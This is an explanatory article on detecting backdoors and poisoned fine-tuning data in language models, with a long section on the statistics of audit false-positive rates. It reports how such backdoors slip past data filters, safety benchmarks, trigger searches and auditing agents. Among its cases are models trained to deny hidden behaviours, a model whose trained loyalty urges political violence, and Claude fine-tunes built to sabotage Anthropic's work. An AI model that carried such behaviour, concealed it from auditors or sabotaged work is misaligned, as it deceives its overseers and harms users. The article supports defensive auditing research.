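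The perfect detection rate comes from attacks that all had the same payload, an invitation to click on a malicious link, although the triggers varied from rare words to a biblical style of writing. Because that invitation has nothing to do with the question, it would probably disturb the gradient even without a trigger. It is not yet known whether the method would detect a payload that looks like an ordinary answer, such as slightly insecure code. The examples that Davies and colleagues describe would be even harder to detect, because the base model might have written them itself.

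### When the behaviour isn't in any line

The harmful training examples discussed so far have contained the trigger and the payload, however well disguised. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) described a different case, which they called an inductive backdoor. The model infers a conditional behaviour from a pattern in its training examples, and the trigger and payload don't have to appear in any of them.

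Suppose every conversation in the garden centre's file is dated between January and November, and the assistant always recommends a plant whose name starts with the same letter as the month: jasmine in January, foxgloves in February, marigolds in March. A model that learned the rule might recommend daffodils in December, although the file mentions neither. Each conversation is harmless and most of the advice may be good, so an auditor could read them all and find no suspicious phrase to test on the finished model. To find the trigger, the auditor would have to notice the rule and extend it to the missing month.

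There is little evidence on how well filters catch such data. Draganov and colleagues tested them on two of Betley's datasets. One contains facts about Adolf Hitler and leads a model to adopt his persona, and the other is about Israeli dishes. When told what the attack was, a language model flagged every poisoned example in both, with almost no false alarms. Comparing word frequencies with those in clean data caught all of the Hitler dataset but none of the dishes dataset. A reader who already knows these patterns can therefore find them, but a provider's auditor would have to guess which of countless possible patterns to look for.

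In subliminal learning, even a reader who knows what the hidden behaviour is may find no sign of it in the training data. One example is the experiment by Clarke and colleagues, in which a model learned to speak German from lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the more usual version, in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love owls and have it write the lists. They discard any reply that contains something other than numbers, then fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too, and mentions them in answers to everyday questions. The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same base model.

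An auditor can't tell from the number lists alone whether a student model will learn its teacher's preference. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned students on 25,800 lists from a teacher that loved cats. When they trained all of a student's weights, the student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. When they trained on the same lists using the smallest version of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts how training can change the weights, the student named the cat 87% of the time.

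Researchers disagree about why this happens. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA. Feng and colleagues found that training all the weights can also pass on the preference, but needs vastly more examples. They think the cause is regularisation, meaning anything that pushes training towards simpler solutions. An outside auditor may not know which method a provider uses. The original experiments found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* notes that OpenAI doesn't give details of its procedure.

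A file of number lists would look odd coming from a garden centre, but Draganov and colleagues got a similar effect with ordinary text. They used a teacher model with a hidden preference for a subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan, to write short answers to everyday instructions. The researchers then removed every answer that seemed to refer to that subject. Student models from other model families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers.

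The team tried 11 defences on this data, including a language-model judge told exactly which preference to look for. None of the word-frequency filters or language-model judges flagged more than 6% of the poisoned examples. The basic versions flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so a flag was almost no evidence of poisoning. After fine-tuning on the Reagan data with a random tenth removed, GPT-4.1 named Reagan as a favourite in 80% of answers. Filtering with the informed judge reduced this only to 64%, and having another model paraphrase every answer reduced it to 60%. In a version with a trigger, models showed a liking for Catholicism mainly when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and this behaviour also survived the judge's filtering and the paraphrasing.

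The data does contain some traces of the preference, though. The informed judge removed one answer that listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party. The term is British, so it may be a real clue in a file that carries a hidden preference for the United Kingdom, but one mention is too little to show an attack. Feng and colleagues report that, in later work, people and language models could often identify the preference by reading such data.

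Weak clues can add up when the auditor judges the file as a whole. Draganov and colleagues trained a classifier to sort examples into five classes, one clean and four with different hidden preferences. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is far too inaccurate for choosing which lines to delete, and filtering with it stopped only one of the four attacks. But if the classifier did equally well on every class, it would assign about 300 lines of a 1,000-line poisoned file to the right preference. Guessing would assign about 200, with a standard deviation of about 13, so the auditor could easily tell the difference.

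To build that classifier, however, the team needed examples of the preferences they were looking for, which a provider wouldn't have. Adding up the classifier's results across lines also works only because every line leans slightly the same way. Draganov and colleagues found that the strength of their attack depends on the poisoned share of the file, not the number of poisoned examples, so adding benign data weakens it. Ten such lines among 990 clean ones would shift the classifier's count by only about one, but they probably wouldn't plant the preference either.

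## Why does testing the finished model miss it?

A safety benchmark is a list of prompts with a method for scoring the replies. A backdoored model can pass it because, when the trigger is absent, it replies much as a clean fine-tune would. Suppose the words "copper kettle" made the garden centre's model stop refusing dangerous requests, instead of making it write limericks. If one prompt in ten million mentions a copper kettle, a benchmark of 10,000 dangerous requests has about a 0.1% chance of containing the trigger. If it doesn't, the model refuses all 10,000 requests and the tester has no reason to suspect anything.

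### The tests that providers run

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for customers, lists 13 categories of harmful content that the company checks for after each fine-tuning job, including hate, violence, self-harm and instructions for crimes. Each category has a pass threshold. If too many of the model's replies in a category fail, OpenAI blocks deployment and tells the customer which category failed.

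Microsoft's Azure cloud service has a similar procedure, described in *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* for models of the GPT-4 generation. Azure scans the training file for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. After training, it simulates conversations with the finished model, looks for the same kinds of harm and labels the model deployable or not deployable.

These checks can catch a model that fine-tuning has made harmful in general. A backdoor could get past them even if a test prompt contained the trigger, because a single bad reply is unlikely to push a category over its threshold. Some payloads also don't obviously belong to any of the categories, such as hate, violence or self-harm. For example, a model might quietly add a security flaw to a customer's code.

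OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service. According to its *Deprecations* page, it stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. Models already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, so a backdoored model that passed the checks could stay in use for some time.

### Backdoored and clean models on the same benchmarks

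Planting a backdoor might damage the rest of the model enough to show up on an ordinary benchmark. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for such damage in about 800 backdoored models. They made these by planting four kinds of payload in six open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion weights: complying with harmful requests, labelling harmful requests as safe, adopting a hostile tone, and disparaging one famous person. For each configuration, they also trained a matched clean model on the same data without the poisoned examples.

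The backdoors could be almost invisible without their triggers. In the strongest cases, Llama-3.3-70B complied with 0% of harmful requests without the trigger and 40% with it. When used to classify requests, it labelled harmful ones safe 8% of the time without the trigger and 96% with it.

The team then tested the models on four general benchmarks: ARC (science questions), HellaSwag and Winogrande (common sense), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions). For every kind of attack, average accuracy across the four stayed within roughly 2.5% of the clean fine-tune. TruthfulQA scores moved more, by between 7.5 points down and 10 points up, according to a summary for a general audience by Hughes, Xing and colleagues. Backdoors that switched off refusals lowered the score, while those that changed the model's tone raised it.

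Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could treat an unusual TruthfulQA score as a sign of tampering, but a provider would have trouble doing this. The comparison requires a copy of the suspect model trained without the poisoned examples, and anyone who could train that copy would already know which examples to leave out. The provider could compare the suspect model with the base model instead, but honest fine-tuning also changes benchmark scores, and the provider would have to know by how much. Poisoned examples also made up 10% of the training data for most of these models, so the shifts in score may be smaller when only ten examples in a thousand are poisoned.

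Some of the backdoors affected behaviour even without the trigger. The Gemma-3-12B model with the strongest refusal backdoor complied with 45% of harmful requests that lacked the trigger, and the equivalent Llama-3.1-8B model complied with 23%. An ordinary safety benchmark could well catch models like these. Hughes and colleagues argue that only backdoors that would pass a regular audit are worth defending against, because a model that failed the audit would never reach users.

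### Guessing the trigger

A tester who suspects a backdoor could try to guess the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, worked mostly with a small model whose vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The number of possible five-token triggers is then

$$
50{,}000^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{23}
$$

That is about nine times as many as a 32,000-token vocabulary allows. The largest vocabulary in Khilar's experiments has 151,665 tokens, which raises the number to about $8 \times 10^{25}$.

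Testing each guess also takes more than one prompt, because a payload may appear on only some of the prompts that contain its trigger. Hughes and colleagues searched for single-token triggers by taking about 24,000 random tokens plus the planted trigger, adding each to about 150 prompts, and ranking them by how often the payload appeared. This required about 3.6 million replies for one model, which takes a lot of computation but is possible. Testing every pair of tokens in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same way would require 375 billion replies.

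The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. But the tester has to know which payload to look for, and high-scoring tokens often had nothing to do with the backdoor. In one Llama-3.1-8B model, the typical random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3-4B model that labelled requests, 97% of the random tokens made it label harmful requests as safe. Inputs like these are jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safety training even though nobody planted them as triggers.

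Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious in itself. But being easy to jailbreak is weak evidence of an attack, because fine-tuning on ordinary data can also make a model less likely to refuse.

A trigger based on meaning can be much easier to find than one would expect from the raw count. The team trained one Llama-3.1-8B backdoor on various ways of referring to Joe Biden, and the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, with success rates of up to 97%. A tester trying a list of well-known politicians would have found it within minutes. The figure of $3 \times 10^{23}$ applies when the attacker picks an arbitrary string and the model responds to nothing else.

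### The Trojan Detection Challenge

Contestants in a 2023 competition had the same difficulty telling planted triggers from accidental ones. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the competition, the Trojan Detection Challenge, whose organisers planted 1,000 triggers in the language model Pythia, ten for each of 100 fixed pieces of text called payloads. Contestants received the model's weights, all 100 payloads and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to find the triggers for the other 80. They knew far more than a provider would about a customer's model.

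The organisers scored the guesses by how closely they matched the planted triggers. For a payload with planted triggers $t_1, \dots, t_m$ and a set of guesses $G$, this score, called recall, was

$$
R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \max_{g \in G} \text{BLEU}(g, t_j)
$$

BLEU measures how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match. The formula pairs each planted trigger with the guess most like it and averages the similarities. A separate score measured how well the guesses made the model produce the payload, whether or not they resembled the planted triggers.

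The winning team scored 0.987 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Maloyan and colleagues put the best recall at around 0.16 and note that random sentences similar to the example triggers would score between 0.14 and 0.17, because short texts share some words by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) uses 0.14 as the baseline, which puts the best entry 0.027 above chance.

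The contestants' methods searched for whatever input most reliably produced the payload. Maloyan and colleagues found that other inputs often did this more reliably than the planted triggers, so the search passed over the triggers. An auditor who finds an input that forces a harmful reply therefore hasn't shown that someone planted it, since models without backdoors also have such inputs.

The challenge is three years old, and Maloyan and colleagues ran their own experiments on a model with only 1.4 billion weights. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* suggests that the gap between forcing a payload and finding its real trigger widens in larger models, but leaves testing this to future work.

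### Feeding the model its own replies

Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a newer approach in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*. They sent a model an everyday prompt, such as a request for a joke, then used each reply as the next prompt for up to ten steps. They expected the text to drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually to contain a trigger. The method is black-box, meaning that the tester sees only the model's input and output text.

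Hasan and Hossain tried 20 starting prompts on each of six backdoored models. The loops exposed five of the six models, although only 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%) produced a payload. Sending the same prompt ten times worked for only one combination, in which the prompt asked for help with lost credentials and the main payload was credential theft.

A modest success rate per prompt can add up. If prompt $j$ exposes the backdoor with probability $\pi_j$ and the prompts are independent, the chance that at least one of $N$ prompts succeeds is

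$$
P = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{N} (1 - \pi_j)
$$

With 20 prompts at 19.2% each, $P$ is nearly 99%. But the models varied too much for an average to be a good guide. Half of the prompts worked on Qwen-3 and none worked on Gemma-3, where adding more prompts wouldn't help if their success rate is also zero.

False alarms add up in the same way. Hasan and Hossain also ran the loops on the six clean base models, and two of the 120 combinations produced a false alarm. Over 20 prompts, that rate would wrongly flag about 29% of clean models if the mistakes were independent. Both false alarms came from Llama-3.2, so one of the six clean models was actually flagged. In one of the false alarms, the model had only listed surveillance cameras among the uses of image recognition. Stopping after four steps removed both false alarms and still exposed five backdoored models, but this result came from the same runs,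 so the shorter loop needs testing on new models.

The experiment was also much easier than finding a rare trigger. Of the 2,000 training examples, 1,600 were malicious, and the training went through the set ten times. The triggers were plain requests such as "delete all files", which can come up naturally in a conversation about computers. There is little reason to expect a chat about coffee to produce an arbitrary five-token string that appeared in ten examples out of a thousand. The detector looked only for known malicious outputs, so it would have missed a payload that nobody had listed.

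### When nobody names the payload

The searches described so far all require the tester to know what the payload looks like. Hughes and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, because every language model has countless harmless behaviours that work like backdoors. For example, if a prompt starts with "Respond Spanish:", the model replies in Spanish. A tester searching for any conditional behaviour would keep finding harmless ones like this, and a well-made backdoor leaves no other trace until its trigger appears.

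In blind tests, researchers plant a behaviour and ask people or auditing agents to find it without telling them what it is. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such a test in 2025, the auditing game that inspired Egler and colleagues. One team planted a hidden objective, and other teams with different levels of access tried to discover it. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, report that asking the model directly succeeded 0% of the time under realistic conditions. Methods that examined the model's internal calculations could recover the objective.

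The hidden objective was general and didn't depend on a particular trigger, so the investigators could see its effects in ordinary conversations. They also had no clean model to examine, so the game couldn't measure false alarms.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran blind tests on a much larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They then trained the models to deny the behaviour. Before the denial training, models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents confessed on about 51% of prompts that asked about it. The more effective kind of denial training cut this to about 2%.

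An auditing agent then examined each model. It could talk to the model and write the model's standing instructions. In some of the 13 set-ups it also had extra tools, including some that read the model's internal calculations, but it never had the training data. With conversation alone, the agent identified the behaviour about 37% of the time. With the best tools, which had a second model write many varied prompts for the suspect model, it succeeded more than 50% of the time.

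The agent easily found flattery and self-promotion, which appeared in nearly every reply, but it often missed behaviours that needed a particular situation, because it never created that situation. One model gave only enthusiastic feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. The agent found this behaviour with a tool that made the model write the user's side of the conversation as well. The model had learned from conversations with Anthropic staff, so it wrote messages from users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, which supplied the trigger.

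Tools that read the model's internal activity were less useful on average, with some exceptions. Among models trained in one way, the agent never found the opposition to AI regulation through conversation alone, but found it 88% of the time with an activation oracle, a language model that answers questions about another model's internal activity. Good tools didn't always help, because the agent tended to use a tool five or ten times and then go back to ordinary conversation.

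All 56 models in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so its success rates don't measure false alarms. The agent could also submit up to ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one was right, so it could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. An agent that tested an honest customer's model this way could make ten false accusations.

### A loyalty that waits for the right user

Lamerton and Roger tested a behaviour with a much narrower trigger. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes to encourage political violence or sabotage if a user expressed extreme views that would benefit one particular politician. The models did this in about 70% of test conversations with both the extreme views and that politician, but in at most 2.5% of conversations without the views and at most 1% of those with a different politician.

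Part of this precision came from counterexamples in the training data, in which the model refused requests that almost matched the trigger. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without them misbehaved in 22% of the conversations where the user's views didn't match the trigger, compared with 1.5% for one trained with them. Testers therefore can't rely on getting close to the trigger to expose a model trained this way.

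The auditors had black-box access, and their prior knowledge varied across five levels. They tried five techniques, from asking direct questions to writing the start of the model's reply and letting it continue, with 30 attempts for each combination of technique, model and level of knowledge. They detected nothing when they knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, or even when they knew which views activated the behaviour but not which politician it served. Knowing the politician helped a little, and the best combination succeeded in five of its 30 attempts (17%).

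None of these techniques falsely detected a loyalty in the study's three clean models, which were the original Qwen models in each size. Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that holds longer conversations with the model. When Petri had both the politician and the activating views, it brought out the behaviour in 40% to 50% of its conversations with the three trained models. But the smallest clean model gave replies that seemed loyal in 70% of its conversations, so those rates are weak evidence that Petri had detected a trained loyalty. A model may go along with an extreme enough prompt whether or not anyone has trained it to.

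An auditor can deal with this by repeating the test with other politicians and checking whether one stands out. Lamerton and Roger did this for the middle-sized model, and the right politician stood out on three of Petri's four scores. But they had to know where to look. A full search would take 50,000 conversations if there were 50 possible politicians, 50 possible conditions and 20 conversations for each pair.

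In this case, reading the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. A language model rated how concerning each of 100 examples was, drawn at random from a file in which 12.5% of the examples were poisoned. Five of the seven examples that got the top rating were poisoned.

### Five models, three of them saboteurs

In January 2026, Anthropic published a blind test that was closer to a real release decision, because the auditor had to clear the safe models as well as catch the harmful ones. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to damage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code. They added two benign fine-tunes and asked a colleague to identify which models were which.

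The models were supposed to carry out the sabotage only when they were working for Anthropic. This is a broad trigger, and an auditor at Anthropic would naturally test for it. The sabotage also spread to some coding tasks unrelated to the company, which made it easier to find, and the researchers hadn't trained the models to hide it. Even so, standard capability benchmarks showed no significant difference between the five models.

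An automated agent generated about 2,100 test conversations, and the human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly, putting the probability of being a saboteur above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model. The evidence came from the models' behaviour in the test conversations and from the private reasoning they wrote before answering.

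The agent would have done much worse alone. It clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs in its overall report and scores, although it almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. The evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations, many of which showed milder misbehaviour. Twenty damning conversations barely change an average over 2,100, but a person who reads the worst-scoring ones will find them. Averages are a poor way to detect behaviour that appears only occasionally, as most backdoors do.

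The task was harder because both benign fine-tunes misbehaved more than Anthropic's commercial version of Sonnet 4.5. Treutlein and colleagues note that the agent could have identified all three saboteurs by itself if the benign fine-tunes had behaved as well as the commercial model. A provider that set its threshold by the commercial model would probably have caught the saboteurs, but it might well have blocked both benign fine-tunes too.

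Treutlein and colleagues expect subtler sabotage to be much harder to catch, particularly if the model's bad work looks like honest mistakes or the model behaves well whenever it recognises a test. Two benign models are also too few to estimate the audit's false-alarm rate, because an auditor who wrongly flags 30% of benign models would still clear both about half the time.

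## What does a detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate tell us?

A provider can decide in advance what share of honest customers it is willing to block by mistake, say 1%. The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of malicious models an auditor catches within that limit. Egler and colleagues report 56.2% for their auditing agent with all its tools. The test included only five benign models, so both percentages may be inaccurate. Even if they are exactly right, most of the customers the provider blocks could still be honest.

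### From scores to a curve

Suppose an auditor investigates 100 malicious and 100 benign models and gives each a risk score from 0 to 10. The scores below are made up and use only six of the eleven possible values to keep the table short. The last two columns give the rates if the provider blocks every model at or above the score in that row.

| Score | Malicious models | Benign models | Detection rate at this threshold | False-positive rate at this threshold |
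|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 9 | 30 | 3 | 50% | 3% |
| 8 | 15 | 7 | 65% | 10% |
| 6 | 10 | 10 | 75% | 20% |
| 4 | 10 | 20 | 85% | 40% |
| 2 | 15 | 60 | 100% | 100% |

With the threshold at 10, the provider blocks 20 malicious models and no benign ones. Lowering it to 9 catches 30 more malicious models but also blocks three benign ones. Each threshold gives one point on a graph with the false-positive rate along the bottom and the detection rate up the side. Joining the points gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random scores would give a diagonal line, and a perfect auditor's curve would reach the top left corner.

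Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curves get their name from radar. Engineers developed them during the Second World War to measure how well radar operators told enemy aircraft from noise such as a flock of birds, and Lusted pointed out their value for radiology in 1960, according to *Interrelationships Among Sensitivity, Precision, Accuracy, Specificity and Predictive Values in Bioassays*.

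The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the height of the curve above 1% on the graph's horizontal axis. In the made-up example, no threshold gives a false-positive rate of exactly 1%, so the detection rate is somewhere between 20% and 50%.

### What accuracy and AUROC leave out

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a simpler measure, but it treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. In the example, accuracy is 73.5% with the threshold at 9 and 77.5% with the threshold at 8 or 6. A provider that chose the most accurate threshold would therefore block 10% or 20% of its honest customers. Accuracy also depends on how common attacks are. If one model in 1,000 is malicious, a provider that releases every model untested has an accuracy of 99.9%.

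AUROC, the area under the ROC curve, doesn't require a threshold. It equals the chance that a random malicious model scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counted as half:

$$
\text{AUROC} = P(S_m > S_b) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S_m = S_b)
$$

Here $S_m$ is the malicious model's score and $S_b$ is the benign model's. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The made-up auditor's AUROC of 0.84 makes it look more useful than it is, because about two thirds of the area under its curve lies where the false-positive rate is above 40%, and no provider would block that many honest customers.

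Auditors with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates at a fixed false-positive rate. Two of the set-ups that Egler and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.811 and differed only in whether the agent could run Python code. At a 1% false-positive rate, the set-up with Python detected 56.2% of malicious cases, while the one without it detected 4.2%.

The practice of reporting detection at a low false-positive rate spread through machine learning from privacy research. A membership-inference attack tries to determine whether a particular example, such as one patient's record, was in a model's training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued that researchers had been judging these attacks by the wrong metrics. One simple attack guesses that an example was in the training data if the model fits it unusually well.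 It was right 60% of the time on an image classifier when half of the test examples came from the training data. But at a 0.1% false-positive rate it identified no training examples, and at any false-positive rate below 20% it did no better than chance. Its accuracy came from recognising examples that were not in the training data, which is little help to an attacker trying to identify people whose records were.

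Carlini and colleagues also compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a serious threat. They recommend reporting the detection rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, along with the whole ROC curve on a logarithmic scale, which spreads out the region near zero. Researchers in several other areas of computer security already reported results this way.

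Low false-positive rates matter in privacy research because a few confident identifications are enough to do harm. A provider has a different reason to care about them. Its honest customers probably far outnumber attackers, so even a small error rate affects many people. A provider more worried about misses could reverse the measure, as *A Full-Pipeline Framework for Evaluating Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests for tasks where coverage matters most. It would fix the share of attacks it is willing to miss and measure how many honest customers it could still clear. In the made-up example, missing no more than 15% of attacks means blocking 40% of honest customers.

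### Eleven possible scores

With only eleven possible scores, many models tie, and the provider has to block or release tied models together, so the example has no threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. Researchers deal with the missing threshold in two ways.

*DIME* (2026), a study of membership inference on image generators, takes the best detection rate at any threshold whose false-positive rate is no higher than 1%. In the example that is the threshold of 10, so the answer is 20%. The alternative is interpolation, which draws a straight line between the neighbouring points $(f_0, t_0)$ and $(f_1, t_1)$ and reads off the height at 1%:

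$$
t = t_0 + \frac{0.01 - f_0}{f_1 - f_0}\,(t_1 - t_0) = 0.20 + \frac{0.01}{0.03} \times 0.30 = 0.30
$$

A provider could achieve the interpolated 30% by blocking every model that scores 10 and a randomly chosen third of those that score 9, but few providers would want to explain to a customer that they had blocked its model at random. Some of the figures in Egler and colleagues' results must be interpolated, since 4.2% of their 160 malicious audits would be 6.7 audits.

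Coarse scores also make the result sensitive to a single audit. In the main result, a threshold of 9 flagged 90 of the 160 malicious audits (56.2%) and one of the 100 benign ones. A threshold of 10 flagged only ten malicious audits (6.2%) and no benign ones. If one more benign audit had scored 9, the threshold of 9 would have had a false-positive rate of 2%. The detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate would then have fallen from 56.2% to about 31% with interpolation, or to 6.2% under the stricter rule.

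Averaging the detection rate over a range of false-positive rates gives a steadier result than measuring it at a single one. *LeakBoost* (2026) reports such a measure, partial AUC, which is the area under only the low end of the ROC curve. If one benign model in the made-up example had scored 9 and the other two had scored 8, the detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate would be 50%. If one of those two had also scored 9, that detection rate would fall to 35% with interpolation and 20% without, but the average over false-positive rates from 0% to 3% would fall only from 46% to 40%. An auditor that gave finer scores, perhaps by averaging several investigations of the same model, would also produce fewer ties.

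### One false alarm in a hundred

The measured false-positive rate is an estimate. If an auditor raises one false alarm in 100 independent audits of benign models, the exact 95% confidence interval for its true false-positive rate runs from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If the true rate were 5.4%, the chance of seeing at most one false alarm would be 2.5%, and if it were 0.03%, the chance of seeing at least one would also be about 2.5%.

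For one alarm in 100, the textbook shortcut of taking the estimate plus or minus about two standard errors gives a range from −1% to 3%. A negative rate is impossible, and the upper end is much too low. When there are no alarms, the shortcut gives an interval of zero width, as if the rate were known to be exactly zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, found that such intervals are usually too narrow when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred cases. One of the two alternatives they recommend, the Wilson interval, gives about 0.2% to 5.4% for one alarm in 100.

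If an auditor raises no alarm on $n$ independent clean cases, the calculation is short. With a true false-positive rate of $p$, the chance of that happening is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows, with 95% confidence:

$$
p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}
$$

| Clean cases, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate still compatible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
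| 5 | 45% |
| 13 | 21% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

Researchers who claim a false-positive rate below 1% therefore need about 300 clean cases with no false alarms. Lamerton and Roger had no false detections with their five basic techniques, but they had only three clean models, so the true rate could be as high as 63%. Doctors have the same difficulty when a small trial finds no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule of three, which approximates the upper limit as $3/n$ for samples larger than 30.

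Choosing the threshold after looking at the scores makes the reported false-positive rate less reliable. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated 1,000 datasets and, for each one, chose the lowest threshold that kept the observed false-positive rate at or below 5%. The true rate was above 5% in about half the datasets. They propose using held-out clean cases to choose a stricter threshold, so that the true rate exceeds the target in no more than a set share of datasets, such as 5%. With that 5% limit, a target false-positive rate of 1% requires at least 299 clean cases. With only 100, even a threshold set at the highest clean score can't guarantee that the limit is met.

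The threshold may also behave differently on new models. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) chose thresholds for a strong membership-inference attack on one set of models and applied them to others. In one experiment, the thresholds were supposed to give a false-positive rate of 0.001%, but the actual rate averaged 0.033% and varied greatly from model to model. A provider that copies a threshold of 9 from a published study faces the same risk, because its customers' models will differ from the study's benign models, and a different training recipe alone may cause false alarms.

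### Twenty audits of the same model

The interval from 0.03% to 5.4% assumes 100 independent audits, but Egler and colleagues ran 20 audits on each of five benign models. If something about a benign model looks suspicious, the agent may well notice it in most of that model's 20 audits. Repeating an audit shows how consistently the agent judges the same model, but a provider needs to know how the agent will judge the next customer's model.

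Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in language-model benchmarks that ask several questions about one passage of text. If the results within a group always agree, each group counts as a single observation. On one reading test, taking the groups into account made the standard error three times as large. Survey researchers use a formula for the number of independent observations that a grouped sample is worth:

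$$
n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}
$$

Here $n$ is the total number of audits, $m$ the number per model, and $\rho$ the correlation between audits of the same model. With $n = 100$ and $m = 20$, the audits are equivalent to about 21 independent ones if the correlation is 0.2, and to only five if it is 1. An auditor that always reached the same verdict on a given model and cleared all five would have 100 clean results, but its false-positive rate on new models could still be as high as 45%. Bowyer and colleagues show that statistical corrections for grouping don't work well with so few groups, so the only real solution is to test more models.

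The detection rate has the same weakness. If the 160 malicious audits were independent, the 56.2% would have a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 64%, but they covered only eight malicious models. The 56.2% is also an average over the attacks tested. An attacker who knows something about the auditor will pick an attack it tends to miss, so the average shouldn't be read as the probability of catching the next attacker.

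### When one job in a thousand is malicious

Suppose, though, that both rates are exactly right, and that a provider receives 100,000 fine-tuning jobs, of which 100 are malicious. The agent flags 56 of the malicious jobs and misses 44. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest jobs, which is 999. Of the 1,055 flagged jobs, only 56 are malicious, or about 5%. In general, if $\pi$ is the base rate (the share of all jobs that are malicious), TPR the detection rate (or true-positive rate) and FPR the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

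$$
P(\text{malicious} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1 - \pi) \cdot \text{FPR}}
$$

| Malicious jobs | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 86% |
| 1 in 100 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% |

In the experiment, 90 of the 91 flagged audits were of malicious models, but only because malicious models made up 62% of the test. In a provider's everyday use, where malicious models are much rarer, a much smaller share of the agent's flags would be correct.

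Passing the audit is also only weak evidence that a job is safe. The provider releases about 98,945 jobs, 44 of them malicious, so a pass lowers the chance that a job is malicious from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 2,250.

Builders of intrusion detectors, which watch computer networks for attackers, have long known about this problem. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed attacks do, because attacks are so rare. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complained that researchers still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) describes a detector that catches 99% of attacks with a 1% false-positive rate. If there are 100 benign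 cases for every attack, it raises 100 false alarms for every 99 attacks it catches. The paper's research team also surveyed researchers behind 30 leading security papers, and 77% of those who replied agreed that the base-rate fallacy is frequent in the field.

Researchers disagree about what to report. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* favours the detection rate together with precision, the share of flags that are correct. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) objects that a detection rate at a low false-positive rate does not account for how rare the target is. Carlini and colleagues prefer the detection and false-positive rates because the base rate is often unknown. For auditing, their choice seems better for published results, since precision measured on a test set that is 62% malicious would be misleading.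 Each provider can then put its own base rate into the formula.

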